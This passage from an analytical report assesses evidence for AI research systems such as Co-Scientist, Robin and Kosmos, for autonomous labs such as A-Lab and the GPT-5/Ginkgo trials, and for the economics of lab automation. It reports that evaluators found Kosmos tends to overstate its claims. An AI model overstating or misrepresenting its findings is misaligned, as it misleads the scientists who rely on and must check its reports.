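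Two of the AI's three drugs worked and neither of Peltz's two did, but this is weak evidence that the AI chose better. If the AI and Peltz were equally good at choosing and two of the five drugs happened to work, both working drugs would be among the AI's three picks 30% of the time. Two successes out of three are also statistically compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

The comparison also wasn't purely between a machine and a person, because people had pointed Co-Scientist towards epigenetics and experts had picked among its hypotheses. If epigenetic drugs generally reduce scarring in these organoids, a few chosen at random might have done just as well, so a random set would have been a useful control. Guan and colleagues tested 14 drugs in all, five of them in this comparison.

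Vorinostat is also on the list of compounds that FutureHouse prepared for Robin's eye experiments. One shared drug is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the concern that AI scientists keep suggesting the same well-studied options.

Guan and colleagues used organoids because they blame the shortage of treatments for liver fibrosis on poor animal and cell models. Organoids, which are human tissue with several cell types, are probably a better model than a single cell line, but they lack the decades of scarring that a patient's liver may have.

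### A question with a known answer

José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the team had published the result, Penadés described the problem to Google's Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations. The first was the team's own answer, that tails taken from viruses let resistance spread to new host species. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't.

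Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that they tested the AI on a question they had already answered because a new hypothesis can take decades to validate. Penadés gives much the same account in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. The design is clever because the bench work is done before the test, so the researchers can check the AI's answer at once.

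It is hard to know how much of the answer was already in print. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025) quoted a New Scientist article saying that the team had published a paper in 2023 and that Co-Scientist was given it. If so, Co-Scientist started with findings that had taken the team years of experiments. Penadés also knew the answer when he wrote the question, so he may have unintentionally narrowed the search through his choice of words.

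The result has value despite both objections. A system that finds the last step in two days is useful even if other people took the earlier steps, and Penadés clearly didn't think the answer was easy to guess. But this was only one question. Good results on twenty such questions, written by people who didn't know the answers, would be much more convincing.

Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the team's decade is also misleading, because the decade includes the experiments that proved the answer. Co-Scientist proposed five explanations, and a laboratory that didn't already know the answer would have had to test at least the first. DeepMind thinks the suggestion would have saved the team years. That could be true, though the system would have had less literature to work with at the start of the decade.

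### Kosmos and data that already exist

Kosmos (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) needs a dataset and a research objective from a scientist. In each cycle it launches up to ten tasks, some for a literature agent and some for an agent that writes and runs analysis code. It summarises the results in a shared record, the world model, and uses this to choose the next tasks. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code on average. Every statement in the final reports cites either a paper or the code behind it.

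To measure accuracy, scientists checked 102 statements from three reports without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 (85.5%) |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 23 (82.1%) |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 19 | 11 (57.9%) |
| All | 102 | 81 (79.4%) |

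Kosmos was therefore weakest at interpretation, the step that matters most for choosing the next experiment. The sample included only 19 statements of this type, so the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos treats statistically significant results as if they were scientifically valuable. Evaluators also found that it tends to overstate its claims.

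In a study of heart scarring, Kosmos's statistical analysis was sound, but the mechanism it proposed was doubtful. Kosmos used Mendelian randomisation, a method that uses the random inheritance of genetic variants to judge whether a protein causes a disease or merely accompanies it. Kosmos and a human team each identified 32 proteins, of which 31 were the same, and both ranked SOD2 first. Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule binds, but current databases predict no such site at that position. Mitchener and colleagues report that wet-lab tests are under way.

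In another case, the dataset limited what the AI could conclude. Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of 17 mice, some of which researchers had cooled in a way that protects the brain from injury. It reached the same conclusion as the original team, that the cold brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also tried to rule out that the brains were making these molecules from scratch, but the data recorded only the amount of each molecule at one moment, not how fast the cells were producing it. More reasoning couldn't have settled the question without another experiment.

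Mitchener and colleagues count seven discoveries, three of which reproduce findings people had already made. The most original concerns the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Kosmos found that as mice age, the genes for flippases lose activity in neurons there. Flippases are proteins that keep a particular fat on the inside of the cell membrane. When this fat appears on the outside, it signals immune cells to eat the neuron. The team saw the same pattern in a second mouse dataset and a similar one in data from people with Alzheimer's disease. This makes the finding more credible, but nobody had yet restored the flippases to see whether the neurons survive.

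### Thinking time and bench time

Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a Kosmos run does about 4.1 months of expert work, assuming that a person needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for each analysis. The collaborating scientists estimated more, averaging 6.1 months for a run of 20 cycles. Both figures probably overstate the time saved. A good scientist wouldn't read 1,500 papers to answer one question, so the first estimate includes some work that nobody would have done. The second relies on the memory and judgement of seven groups, and several of their members helped write the paper.

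People must then check the output. A run yields three or four narratives of about 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims in total. At the measured accuracy, some 15 to 20 of these would be wrong, and the report does not mark which ones. Mitchener and colleagues say that experts need a lot of time to find the valuable discoveries and that no automated method can do it reliably.

Even with checking included, the thinking is fast compared with the experiments. The ageing study used mice up to 28 months old, which a laboratory can't prepare at short notice, while Kosmos ran for at most 12 hours. For Robin, FutureHouse reports only the total time from conceiving the system to submitting the paper, which was two and a half months and included writing the software. Each round of Robin's testing needed cells that had matured for a week after filling their wells, but a laboratory can keep spare plates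 growing while the AI reads, so that week doesn't have to delay every round.

These times suggest that the laboratory is now the slower part of the loop. If so, under the earlier model, further improvements to reasoning in biology would help mainly by raising the hit rate, and case reports are a poor way to measure that.

### The missing failures

Zitnik acknowledges that AI scientists have produced findings that laboratories confirmed, but describes the evidence for the full loop as "still often anecdotal". The main problem with anecdotes here is that they don't show how many hypotheses were tested in total.

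Robin's hit rate is hard to establish because the sources give different numbers of candidates. The preprint describes five in the first round and ten in the second, while FutureHouse's post gives ten for the first. The preprint's list of drugs has 21 compounds, which would fit ten candidates in each round, since one candidate was a pair of compounds. If Y-27632, ripasudil and KL001 were the only successes, the hit rate was 20% on the first count and 15% on the second. Two of the three block the same enzyme, so they aren't independent successes. There is also no rate for comparison, such as the share of low-ranked drugs that would have worked. Robin generated hypotheses for ten other diseases too, but Ghareeb and colleagues report experiments only for macular degeneration.

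Kosmos has a similar gap. For three of the seven discoveries, including the work on cooled brains and heart scarring, the team first ran Kosmos on differently prepared data. Those runs had a different focus and gave different results, which the team didn't publish. Adjusting the input is normal when developing a tool, and Mitchener and colleagues disclose it. But a scientist who runs Kosmos once, without a known answer to compare with the output, may get a less useful result.

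Selection between laboratories could matter even more. Suppose an AI's suggestions work only 5% of the time, and 100 laboratories each test three of them. There is about an even chance that at least one laboratory will see two or more successes. That laboratory would have a result worth publishing, and most of the others would not. There is no evidence that this happened with the liver drugs, but the published result can't rule it out.

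The cases show that an AI scientist can produce a hypothesis worth testing within hours or days, and that some of these hypotheses hold up in human cells. They don't show how often this happens or whether a field is moving faster. Testing for faster progress would require counting the lasting findings from laboratories that use these systems and from similar ones that don't.

DeepMind is giving independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and funding their wet-lab experiments, which may provide better evidence. If the scientists register every hypothesis before testing it, include some that the system ranked low, and publish the failures, they could produce the first hit rate for an AI scientist that doesn't depend on who chose to write a paper.

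## Trials in which AI systems directed laboratory machines

In the trials of Robin and Co-Scientist, people did the bench work. In other trials, software chose the experiments and machines carried out most of the steps. Some of these trials used a complete automated platform, and others added an AI agent to instruments that a laboratory already had. Far more laboratories could add an agent than build a platform, but *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) points out that the agent then has to be connected to equipment that was not designed for automation.

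### The A-Lab's first 17 days

Berkeley's A-Lab is a complete platform for making inorganic powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues gave it a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable, and its task was to find ways to make them.

For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five recipes by looking for known materials similar to the target, much as a chemist would. A second model proposed a temperature. The robots carried out the recipe, ground up the product and X-rayed it. If the target made up less than half of the product, a program called ARROWS3 chose the next recipe.

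ARROWS3 is based on the assumption that solids usually react two at a time, and it records which pairs have reacted and what they formed. It avoids routes through very stable intermediate compounds, because these leave little energy to drive the final reaction. For one calcium iron phosphate, the first intermediates left only 8 millielectronvolts per atom for the last step. ARROWS3 found a route that left 77, and the yield rose by about 70%. If a new recipe would form intermediates already observed in the lab, the program can use its records to infer the outcome without a test, which can cut the number of recipes to try by up to 80%.

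The A-Lab tested 353 recipes over 17 days, and 30% of them produced their targets. By the corrected count, it made 36 of 57 target compounds, though many samples contained a lot of by-product. Recipes modelled on the literature produced 30 of the 36. ARROWS3 found recipes for the other six after the first ones had failed.

People had limited which experiments the lab could run, and those limits explain some of its failures. The lab heated its samples for only four hours and could not regrind and reheat them. Of the 17 compounds it failed to make, 11 involved slow reactions. Researchers reground those samples by hand, heated them to higher temperatures and obtained two more targets. A faster version of the same lab would also have missed those two, because its software could not choose to regrind samples.

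### Whether the materials were new

Szymanski and colleagues reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in a paper originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. Outside researchers questioned whether the compounds were new and whether the team had identified them correctly from the X-ray data.

X-rays scatter off the regularly spaced atoms in a crystal and produce a pattern of peaks. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so its software compared each sample's pattern with one simulated from the target's calculated structure. Different compounds can have very similar patterns, which makes them hard to tell apart in a mixture. The calculated structures also give each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas in a real sample two elements may share positions at random. Szymanski and colleagues counted either the ordered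 or the disordered version as a success. The disordered version of a predicted compound may be a known substance rather than a new one.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in *Author Correction* (2026) that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, with reviewers checking their work, and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes. They found the other four inconclusive. They also dropped a compound they had included in the training data by mistake.

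An error rate of up to one in ten is tolerable for automatic analysis if somebody checks the results. The concession about novelty matters more, because it means the trial doesn't show that the software and robots discovered new materials. The trial is still good evidence that they can find recipes for compounds missing from the software's training data.

### The A-Lab in 2026

The A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American. People still refine the machines and set the direction of the research. They are also installing a furnace system that will monitor reactions as they happen. Until now, the lab has had data only on what went into the furnace and what came out.

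Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the lab, says speed also changes how people think. People lose interest when they have to wait three months for an answer, he says, but stay engaged and ask different questions when it comes quickly. If he is right, more throughput can improve reasoning, at least in people, so the two are harder to separate than they are in the earlier model.

### 36,000 mixtures for one protein

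OpenAI and Ginkgo ran a much larger search to improve cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract of broken-open bacteria instead of in living cells. The extract needs DNA that encodes the protein, plus salts, sugars, energy sources and chemical building blocks, and the best amount of one ingredient can depend on the amounts of the others. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find mixtures that would make a glowing green protein at the lowest cost per gram.

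GPT-5 designed plates that each held four copies of 78 mixtures. Each well held 20 microlitres. The standard protocol fixed 9 of these for the extract, the DNA and a basic buffer, and GPT-5 could fill the other 11 from a list of reagents. A program rejected any design that the laboratory couldn't run. Ginkgo's machines then mixed the ingredients, usually incubated the plates for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed. GPT-5 received the results, wrote a notebook entry about them and designed the next plates.

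The six rounds used 480 plates and nearly 30,000 mixtures. Smith and colleagues tested about 36,000 mixtures in total, counting all the plates they ran in six months. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 another group had reported in 2025, and made 27% more protein per litre.

Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols and prepared the extract, the DNA and the stock solutions. GPT-5 noted in early notebook entries that results from copies of the same mixture had a spread of more than 40% of the average. The staff changed several stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and the typical spread fell to 17%.

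### Where the 40% saving came from

According to the published figures, a litre of the best mixture cost about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the earlier one. The saving per unit of protein therefore came about equally from a cheaper mixture and from more protein per litre. More than four-fifths of the reduction in cost per litre came from using less extract and less DNA. Extract fell from 30% to 25% of the volume, and the DNA concentration fell from 8.7 to 5 nanomolar. The lower amounts were standard in the protocol, so people probably chose them.

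GPT-5 found reagents that produced more protein from less extract, but after the third round, the staff also changed the DNA's design and improved how they prepared the extract. Smith and colleagues took the $698 baseline from the other group's published figures, so the comparison doesn't show how well the older recipe would have performed with Ginkgo's better extract.

Performance jumped in the fourth round, when almost everything else changed too. GPT-5 gained internet access, software for analysing data, more detailed measurements and the paper that described the $698 recipe. As OpenAI emphasises, GPT-5 set the new record within three rounds of getting a computer, a browser and relevant papers, but those rounds also had the better extract and DNA, so the trial can't separate the effects of the new tools and papers from those of the better materials.

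GPT-5 gave the clearest sign of good reasoning before it saw the other group's paper, when it identified the most expensive reagents as a problem and suggested cheaper ways to supply or regenerate them. Its suggestions included several ingredients that had been critical to the other group's savings. It also proposed various enzymes, but most went untested because the researchers couldn't buy them.

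Judging the designs in advance was less useful. In the first three rounds, a second language model, prompted to act as a principal investigator, scored GPT-5's designs. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in the next two rounds, which had no scoring. Robin's tournament relied on similar judgements, so this result is a reason to test whether such rankings help.

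The machines also optimised something slightly different from what Smith and colleagues reported. The robots searched in 384-well plates, but the $422 figure comes from small tubes that people prepared by hand, where the mixture gets more oxygen. The winning recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes and only 0.29 in the plates. Of the six best recipes, it did worst in the plates, and the recipe that did best there came fifth in tubes. The plate test was therefore a far from perfect predictor of tube results, even though the two tests differed in little more than the container. This doesn't show that the plate test was useless, because all six recipes were good and some of the plate results were noisy.

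### Three semiconductors at the first attempt

Google has tried adding an agent to existing equipment. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes an extended version of Co-Scientist that worked with a partly automated furnace for chemical vapour deposition, which heats ingredients until their vapours react and form a thin film on a surface. Gemini 3 Deep Think adapted recipes to the laboratory's constraints within minutes, and three semiconductors (molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide) each grew as a single layer on the first attempt.

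*一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (孙, 2026) is a Chinese science newspaper's interview with Haozhe Wang of Duke University, whose group worked with Google on the experiments. Wang says the model was useful because published recipes often depend on one laboratory's equipment and habits, so students spend months adjusting them to their own furnace. His group gave the model the literature and details of its equipment, and the model looked for settings that would work on that furnace. Wang doesn't call this a fully closed loop, because people remained very important.

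According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Gemini controlled the equipment directly, but people still loaded the samples. Crystals from the quick recipes were smaller and less uniform than crystals from optimised recipes. The model had therefore found settings that worked, but somebody would still have to improve them. Finding such settings is usually the first stage of developing a recipe. Schmidgall doesn't know whether the recipes would work in other laboratories.

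A less familiar material took much longer. The team wanted to make a MXene, one of a family of very thin materials that usually contain a metal and carbon. The conventional ingredient, titanium tetrachloride, is toxic and reacts violently with air. The AI suggested replacing it with hexachloroethane, a powder that is easier to handle, and then generated more than 200 recipes. After about 25 experiments, the researchers saw a signal characteristic of the material they wanted. The product has layers like a MXene's, but the researchers have not yet confirmed its atomic structure.

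### Reasoning or throughput

The trials needed vastly different numbers of experiments. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) reports a search that used only 18 experiments. Its system, SynAgent, deposited thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material, and could revise a written explanation of the process after each result. It found that crystallisation began abruptly above a certain temperature and that the films grew best between 650 and 690°C.

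| Trial | Experiments | Sign that reasoning helped | Sign that throughput helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | 353 | Six targets formed only after ARROWS3 had learned from failures | 70% of recipes failed, so the lab needed many attempts |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | About 36,000 | GPT-5 suggested important reagents before it saw them in the other group's paper | The best cost fell in every round as data accumulated |
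| Semiconductors at Duke | 3 | All three grew at the first attempt | None |
| MXene at Duke | About 25 | The AI found a safer ingredient | The first promising signal took about 25 attempts |
| SynAgent | 18 | It found a narrow temperature range in few experiments | None |

None of these trials varied the quality of reasoning while holding the number of experiments fixed, or the other way round. The A-Lab comes closest, since it ran ARROWS3's recipes on the same robots as the recipes from the literature, and they raised the number of compounds made from 30 to 36. But the targets ARROWS3 worked on also got extra attempts, so some of the six additional compounds might have formed if the lab had tried more recipes from the literature.

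In the OpenAI and Ginkgo trial, the number of plates in a round doesn't explain the improvement well. The first round used 146 plates, while the round with the big improvement used 48. By then, however, GPT-5 could also learn from the 242 earlier plates. A fairly small extra experiment could have separated the effect of GPT-5's planning from that of the number of plates. GPT-5 and a conventional Bayesian optimiser could each have planned 20 plates using the same batch of extract, and GPT-5 could then have repeated the search with only five. This would have taken 45 plates, less than a tenth of the number used in the six rounds. ARIA's blending test gave different models the same task and instruments, but its laboratory was simulated.

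The furnace experiment is the strongest evidence for the importance of reasoning. Wenbin Kang, a mechanical engineer at City University of Hong Kong, told 孙 that Bayesian optimisation finds a good recipe through repeated experiments, whereas the model used its existing knowledge of the process. He thinks the model's approach could be at least ten times as efficient if the result holds up. All three attempts succeeded, which is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%. The months that the AI saved are an estimate, because nobody grew the same films from a student's first recipe for comparison.

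The results suggest that throughput matters more as a search moves beyond the published literature. Researchers have published a great deal about the three semiconductors, so a model could get the settings nearly right from the literature and information about the furnace, and a faster furnace would have added little. With the MXene, the researchers used an ingredient that was new to their laboratory and needed repeated attempts even with the AI's help. GPT-5 had plenty of literature on cell-free synthesis, but its task was to beat the best published result, and no paper explained how to do that. This interpretation rests on a few cases, which also differ in many other ways.

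### Why chemistry, materials and plates came first

In all of these trials, people could list the variables (such as powders, temperatures and volumes) in advance, and a machine could set them. Graphene-Info's *New embodied AI system realizes first AI-created graphene and graphene FET* describes another example, a robotic system called Qumus that makes graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick). When searching for a flake large enough for a working device, Qumus varied only four settings. GPT-5 had many more variables, but every mixture went through nearly the same physical procedure.

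The successes therefore fall mostly within the exception that Rodriques made for high-throughput work. They don't refute his doubts about one-off experiments, since none of these systems had to carry out many unrelated procedures in sequence. Coley's description of autonomous laboratories as fenced-in explorers fits these systems well.

The readout was quick too. The software can judge within a day or so whether an attempt worked from an X-ray pattern or the brightness of a well, and either is easy to turn into a score. Zitnik's biomedical tests, by contrast, are slow and only partly informative. Smith and colleagues made even the protein synthesis problem easier by using a protein that glows, which the plate reader could measure directly. When they tried one of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six showed up in a standard laboratory test, and a more sensitive method detected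 nine.

Researchers also choose problems that suit their machines, so the pattern partly reflects which problems they have tried. Kang expects change to come first in the fields whose experiments are easiest to automate, beginning with thin films, two-dimensional materials and semiconductor process development.

Language models could widen the range somewhat by making machines easier to reprogram. Ginkgo's staff wrote the protocols for GPT-5, but *Quantitative control and recording of materials-synthesis processes using an automated experimentation platform* (2026) describes an agent, built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, that writes new control code when researchers change the equipment. The agent first lists the devices, order of steps, waiting times and measurements in a structured file. Researchers can save and reuse code that works. This reduces the programming needed for a new experiment, but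 the laboratory still needs a machine that can do each step.

### Errors in a fast loop

Software that chooses the next experiment may act on a wrong reading before a person has seen it. In the A-Lab, if the software wrongly recorded a target as made, the search for a recipe would end. A misidentified intermediate could do more damage, because ARROWS3 uses recorded intermediates to rule out recipes without testing them. One wrong entry could eliminate a recipe that works, and no later experiment would reveal the mistake.

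False successes matter most when real ones are rare. Suppose one recipe in 100 works, and the software recognises every real success but also mistakes 2% of the failures for successes. About two-thirds of the reported successes would then be false. Running ten times as many experiments would produce ten times as many real and false successes, so the proportion would stay the same. Better analysis or choosing recipes that are more likely to work would lower it.

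GPT-5's conclusions about individual ingredients could be wrong because it also chose which mixtures contained them. In the last round, mixtures with spermidine, a small molecule found in living cells, typically produced nearly twice as much protein as those without it. GPT-5 attributed this to spermidine stabilising nucleic acids and helping ribosomes work. Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible but say they need further experiments. If GPT-5 tended to add spermidine to recipes that were already promising, those mixtures would have done better even if spermidine had no effect. A direct test would compare otherwise identical mixtures with and without it.

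Smith and colleagues found fundamental design errors in only two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 used the wrong factor to convert between units of volume, so the wells received only glucose and ribose. They made no protein, which made the mistake easy to catch. A smaller error, such as a slightly wrong dose of one reagent, could have produced a result that looked ordinary and influenced the next round of designs.

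Smith and colleagues guarded against misleading plate results by retesting the best mixtures from the fourth round in larger plates and in tubes. The A-Lab's corrected count also depended on a slower check, in which researchers examined the X-ray patterns by hand. Such checks take skilled people's time, and a lab working at 100 times a researcher's speed can produce far more results than people can check this way.

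## What laboratory automation costs and which experiments it can do

Few laboratories own anything like the A-Lab or Ginkgo's carts, and most biologists still work by hand. *Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory* (Holland and Davies, 2020) cites an analysis of published methods in which 89% of papers included a manual procedure that a machine could have done. Holland and Davies attribute this to short grants, procedures that keep changing, and a cultural preference for spending on people rather than equipment.

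### Prices

Holland and Davies borrowed a seven-level scale of automation from manufacturing and gave a laboratory example and a rough price for each level.

| Level | Example | Cost in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare hands | Washing glassware | £0 |
| 2. Simple hand tool | Scalpel | £10–30 |
| 3. Adjustable hand tool | Pipette | £100–200 |
| 4. Powered hand tool | Handheld dispenser | £200–300 |
| 5. Machine for one task | Centrifuge | £500–60,000 |
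| 6. Machine that people can reconfigure | Microscope with a motorised stage | £70,000–120,000 |
| 7. Fully automatic system | Automated cell culture | £100,000–1,000,000 |

University biology laboratories rarely go beyond level 5. Most of their level 5 machines do things that no person could do, such as spinning a tube at high speed, but someone still has to prepare the samples, load them and take them out.

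A liquid handler, which replaces manual work, now costs about $40,000 to $100,000. A common type of robot arm, which reaches about 85 centimetres and lifts five kilograms, costs $25,000 to $35,000. Complete systems cost far more. The Innovative Genomics Institute has a $1 million set-up that isolates microbes from the guts of cattle. Scientific American reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has a $47 million system from Ginkgo. *Scales of Instrumentation and Automation* (2026), a blog post by a Ginkgo employee, says that the same laboratory ordered more than 90 carts. If the $47 million covers that order, the average is about half a million dollars per cart, including instruments and software.

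Staff add to these costs. The cattle project needs one automation engineer and one microbiologist. At an assumed $100 an hour including overheads, a full-time engineer costs about $200,000 a year, so five years of the engineer's time costs as much as the machines.

### Programming a liquid handler

A trained person can move a measured amount of liquid from a tube to a well in about 15 seconds. They watch the liquid enter the pipette tip and correct for anything odd without thinking much about it. For a liquid-handling robot to do the same transfer, somebody has to work out the steps and corrections in advance.

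The engineer first writes out every movement: pick up a tip, draw 5 microlitres from one position, release it at another, discard the tip. The engineer then adjusts the machine to suit the liquid, setting how fast it draws the liquid up and releases it, how long it pauses, how much air it blows out afterwards, how fast the tip withdraws and about a dozen other things. Water is easy to handle, but glycerol is thick and clings to the tip, so finding the right settings for it usually takes trial and error.

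The program also needs an exact map of the deck, the surface that holds the plates, tips and reservoirs. The map includes the height of each plate's rim and the dimensions of its wells. If plates from a different supplier differ slightly, someone has to measure them and enter a new definition. Finally, the engineer has to decide what the machine should do when a tip fails to attach, a sensor misses the liquid or something clogs. It could stop, try again or skip the well, and a bad choice can ruin the whole plate.

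Automation engineers don't find most lab procedures especially difficult to automate. They can often get one working in hours, though a very unusual one might take weeks. So a procedure can be possible to automate and still not be worth the effort.

Drug screening is usually worth automating. Testing 10,000 compounds at eight doses each takes 80,000 wells. At 15 seconds a well, a person with a single-tip pipette would need 333 hours to add the compounds and would probably make mistakes. A pipette with several tips would help, but the work would still be tedious.

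### How many runs repay the set-up

The number of runs needed to recover the cost of programming is:

runs needed = set-up cost / (human cost per run − robot cost per run)

Suppose an engineer takes 40 hours, at $100 an hour, to set up the automation of a moderately complex procedure, for a total of $4,000. This adds 40 cents to the cost of each run if the procedure is run 10,000 times, but $80 if it is run 50 times, in which case it would usually be cheaper to ask a person to do the work.

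Suppose a run costs $15 by hand and $5 by robot. A laboratory that spends $4,000 on set-up breaks even after 400 runs. If software cuts the set-up to one hour, or $100, the laboratory breaks even after 10. Many procedures that a laboratory repeats a few dozen times would then be worth automating on the same machine.

Better reasoning could directly increase laboratory automation, because a language model can turn a scientist's description into a script, find the dimensions of a plate and suggest settings for an unfamiliar liquid. Ordinary software should probably still calculate the volumes, because GPT-5 ruined a plate in the Ginkgo trial by converting units wrongly. How much money this saves depends on how much checking the script needs. If an engineer spends one hour on the set-up and another four watching the first runs, the cost is $500 and the break-even point is 50 runs.

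The formula doesn't include the price of the machine. At a saving of $10 a run, a $70,000 liquid handler needs 7,000 runs to pay for itself, even if programming is free. A laboratory that does 20 different procedures 50 times each in a year makes 1,000 runs, so it would need seven years to recover the price. Ten such laboratories sharing the machine would recover it in under nine months. Cheaper programming therefore helps most where a machine is already idle or many users can share it.

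A reader of the Ginkgo employee's post similarly says that the semiconductor industry automated its factories long ago, but biotechnology companies rarely run enough samples to justify the cost. Another reader replies that the comparison is overstated because biological processes are harder to handle mechanically than computer chips are.

Cost per run also leaves out some benefits of automation. Holland and Davies point out that machines vary less than tired people do, and that fewer manual steps can reduce contamination. A robot slower than a person can still be worth having if it frees the person to do something else. These benefits could justify automating a procedure well before the 400th run, particularly when a bad result would send a project in the wrong direction.

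### Connecting the instruments

If an experiment needs several machines, they have to be connected as well as programmed. Each manufacturer tends to supply its own software, so a specialist has to write code that passes instructions and data between the machines. In August 2026 Anthropic gave a first group of laboratories and manufacturers an early version of a shared standard for connecting them. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* says that connecting equipment usually takes weeks or months, and that the standard cuts this to hours or minutes.

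The standard uses a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. Every driver accepts the same simple kinds of command, such as reading or setting a temperature. Some facts aren't in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm, so users add notes about them in ordinary language, or an AI agent interviews the users and writes the notes. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. An agent can use this file to operate a device it has never encountered.

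Reasoning about every movement would be too slow for some equipment, but the agent can write a script to control it instead. In one test, Claude learned to align a laser by repeatedly adjusting it and checking through a camera how the beam had moved. It then wrote a fixed script that did the whole alignment with a single command. The same approach might work for adjusting a liquid handler's settings, with a balance or camera to show how much liquid came out, but the laser test doesn't establish that.

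The early results are promising. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used instruments spread over three computers with incompatible software to measure how cells or molecules respond to different doses, and did so about three times faster than before. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an agent wrote a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. But these results were reported by partners Anthropic chose, and there is no count of the projects in which the standard didn't help. The reduction from weeks to minutes is in the time it takes to connect the machines, and someone or something still has to find out how the glycerol behaves.

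Anthropic acknowledges two other limits. The standard doesn't work with devices that have no programming interface, which excludes some laboratory equipment. And when protein samples foamed at the drug company Genentech, which a person at the bench would probably have seen, researchers had to guide Claude to recognize that the errors were a physical problem and not a software bug.

### The long tail of rare experiments

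In the first year of his PhD, Andrew Carroll was trying to watch plant cells regrow their walls. Coconut water contains hormones that help the cells recover, but harsh processing makes it useless, so he couldn't use a carton of it. He cycled to a supermarket, bought a coconut, cracked it open in the laboratory and used the filtered water in the experiment.

Carroll tells this story to explain a prediction he published in February 2026. He expects automation to advance one procedure at a time, starting with those that laboratories run on a huge scale. Most kinds of laboratory task are ones that each laboratory does rarely, and he thinks these will have to wait until robots can do skilled manual work in general, such as plumbing or electrical repairs. He does not claim that AI will never be able to do them.

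His PhD included plenty of work that machines can now do, such as cloning genes and growing bacteria that carry them. It also included freezing samples under high pressure, crossing plants, and testing fabric dyes. He says that if a machine had done all his cloning, he would have spent the time at the microscope. Amdahl's law applies here too, because the work that wasn't automated would still have limited how fast he could go.

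Rare procedures are hard to automate for two different reasons. Some consist of steps that existing machines can do, and cheaper programming would make many of these worth automating. Others include a step that no available machine can do, such as cracking a coconut. Better programming wouldn't solve that problem, so the break-even calculation doesn't apply to them.

Some work with living cells is easy to automate, and some is hard. Recursion, a drug company in Utah, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week by imaging cells in identical plates, according to Scientific American. Engineers have also built systems that grow stem cells in bulk. But laboratories that make lentivirus, a virus used to carry genes into cells, often still do it by hand, because good batches depend on specialist adjustments and contract manufacturers give priority to clinical customers. The difficulty of automating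 cell culture often comes more from the variety of the work than from the cells themselves.

Animal work is harder to automate because animals move and differ from one another. Injecting a mouse's tail vein, an example from Rodriques, requires fine perception and dexterity with an uncooperative animal. Cheaper programming won't help much with such procedures, although automated cages and instruments can take some of the measurements.

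Carroll also worries about the effect on funding. A project that produces a large, standard dataset is easy to explain to an investor or a grant committee, and automation makes such projects better value for money. Small projects with peculiar methods may then lose funding, even though they answer different questions. If he is right, research would look faster when measured by the number of experiments, while some kinds of discovery became rarer.

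### General-purpose robots

A robot that could use ordinary equipment would help with both parts of the long tail, since nobody would need to design a new machine for each step. Holland and Davies describe a simple version from 2020, a mobile robot that moved between benches in a chemistry laboratory, dispensing ingredients and stopping only to charge. It used an algorithm to choose promising mixtures, but its physical work was repetitive.

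Robots have since become more capable. Companies have tried humanoid robots in car factories, and researchers use language models to plan robots' actions and write their control code. Medra, a start-up, has robot arms that can take a sample out of a centrifuge, uncap it and transfer the contents to another vial. But laboratory work is very different from most of the tasks that general robot models were trained on.

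This progress makes Carroll's general robots seem less far off, but they would also need to be very reliable to do laboratory work. Suppose an experiment has 20 handling steps, a mistake in any of them ruins it, and the robot succeeds at each step 96% of the time. It would finish only 44% of experiments. To finish 95%, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time. A robot that could detect and repair its mistakes would not need to be as reliable at each step. Some mistakes are easy to repair, such as dropping an empty tube, but others, such as adding too much of a reagent, can be invisible and permanent.

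Better perception could also make automation cheaper. Zeon Systems, a start-up, is trying to use cameras and AI to correct the errors of inexpensive robots, such as a badly attached pipette tip. A laboratory could then buy a less precise machine. In the earlier illustration, halving the price of the $70,000 liquid handler would save $35,000, as much as automating 3,500 runs.

### The record of cloud labs

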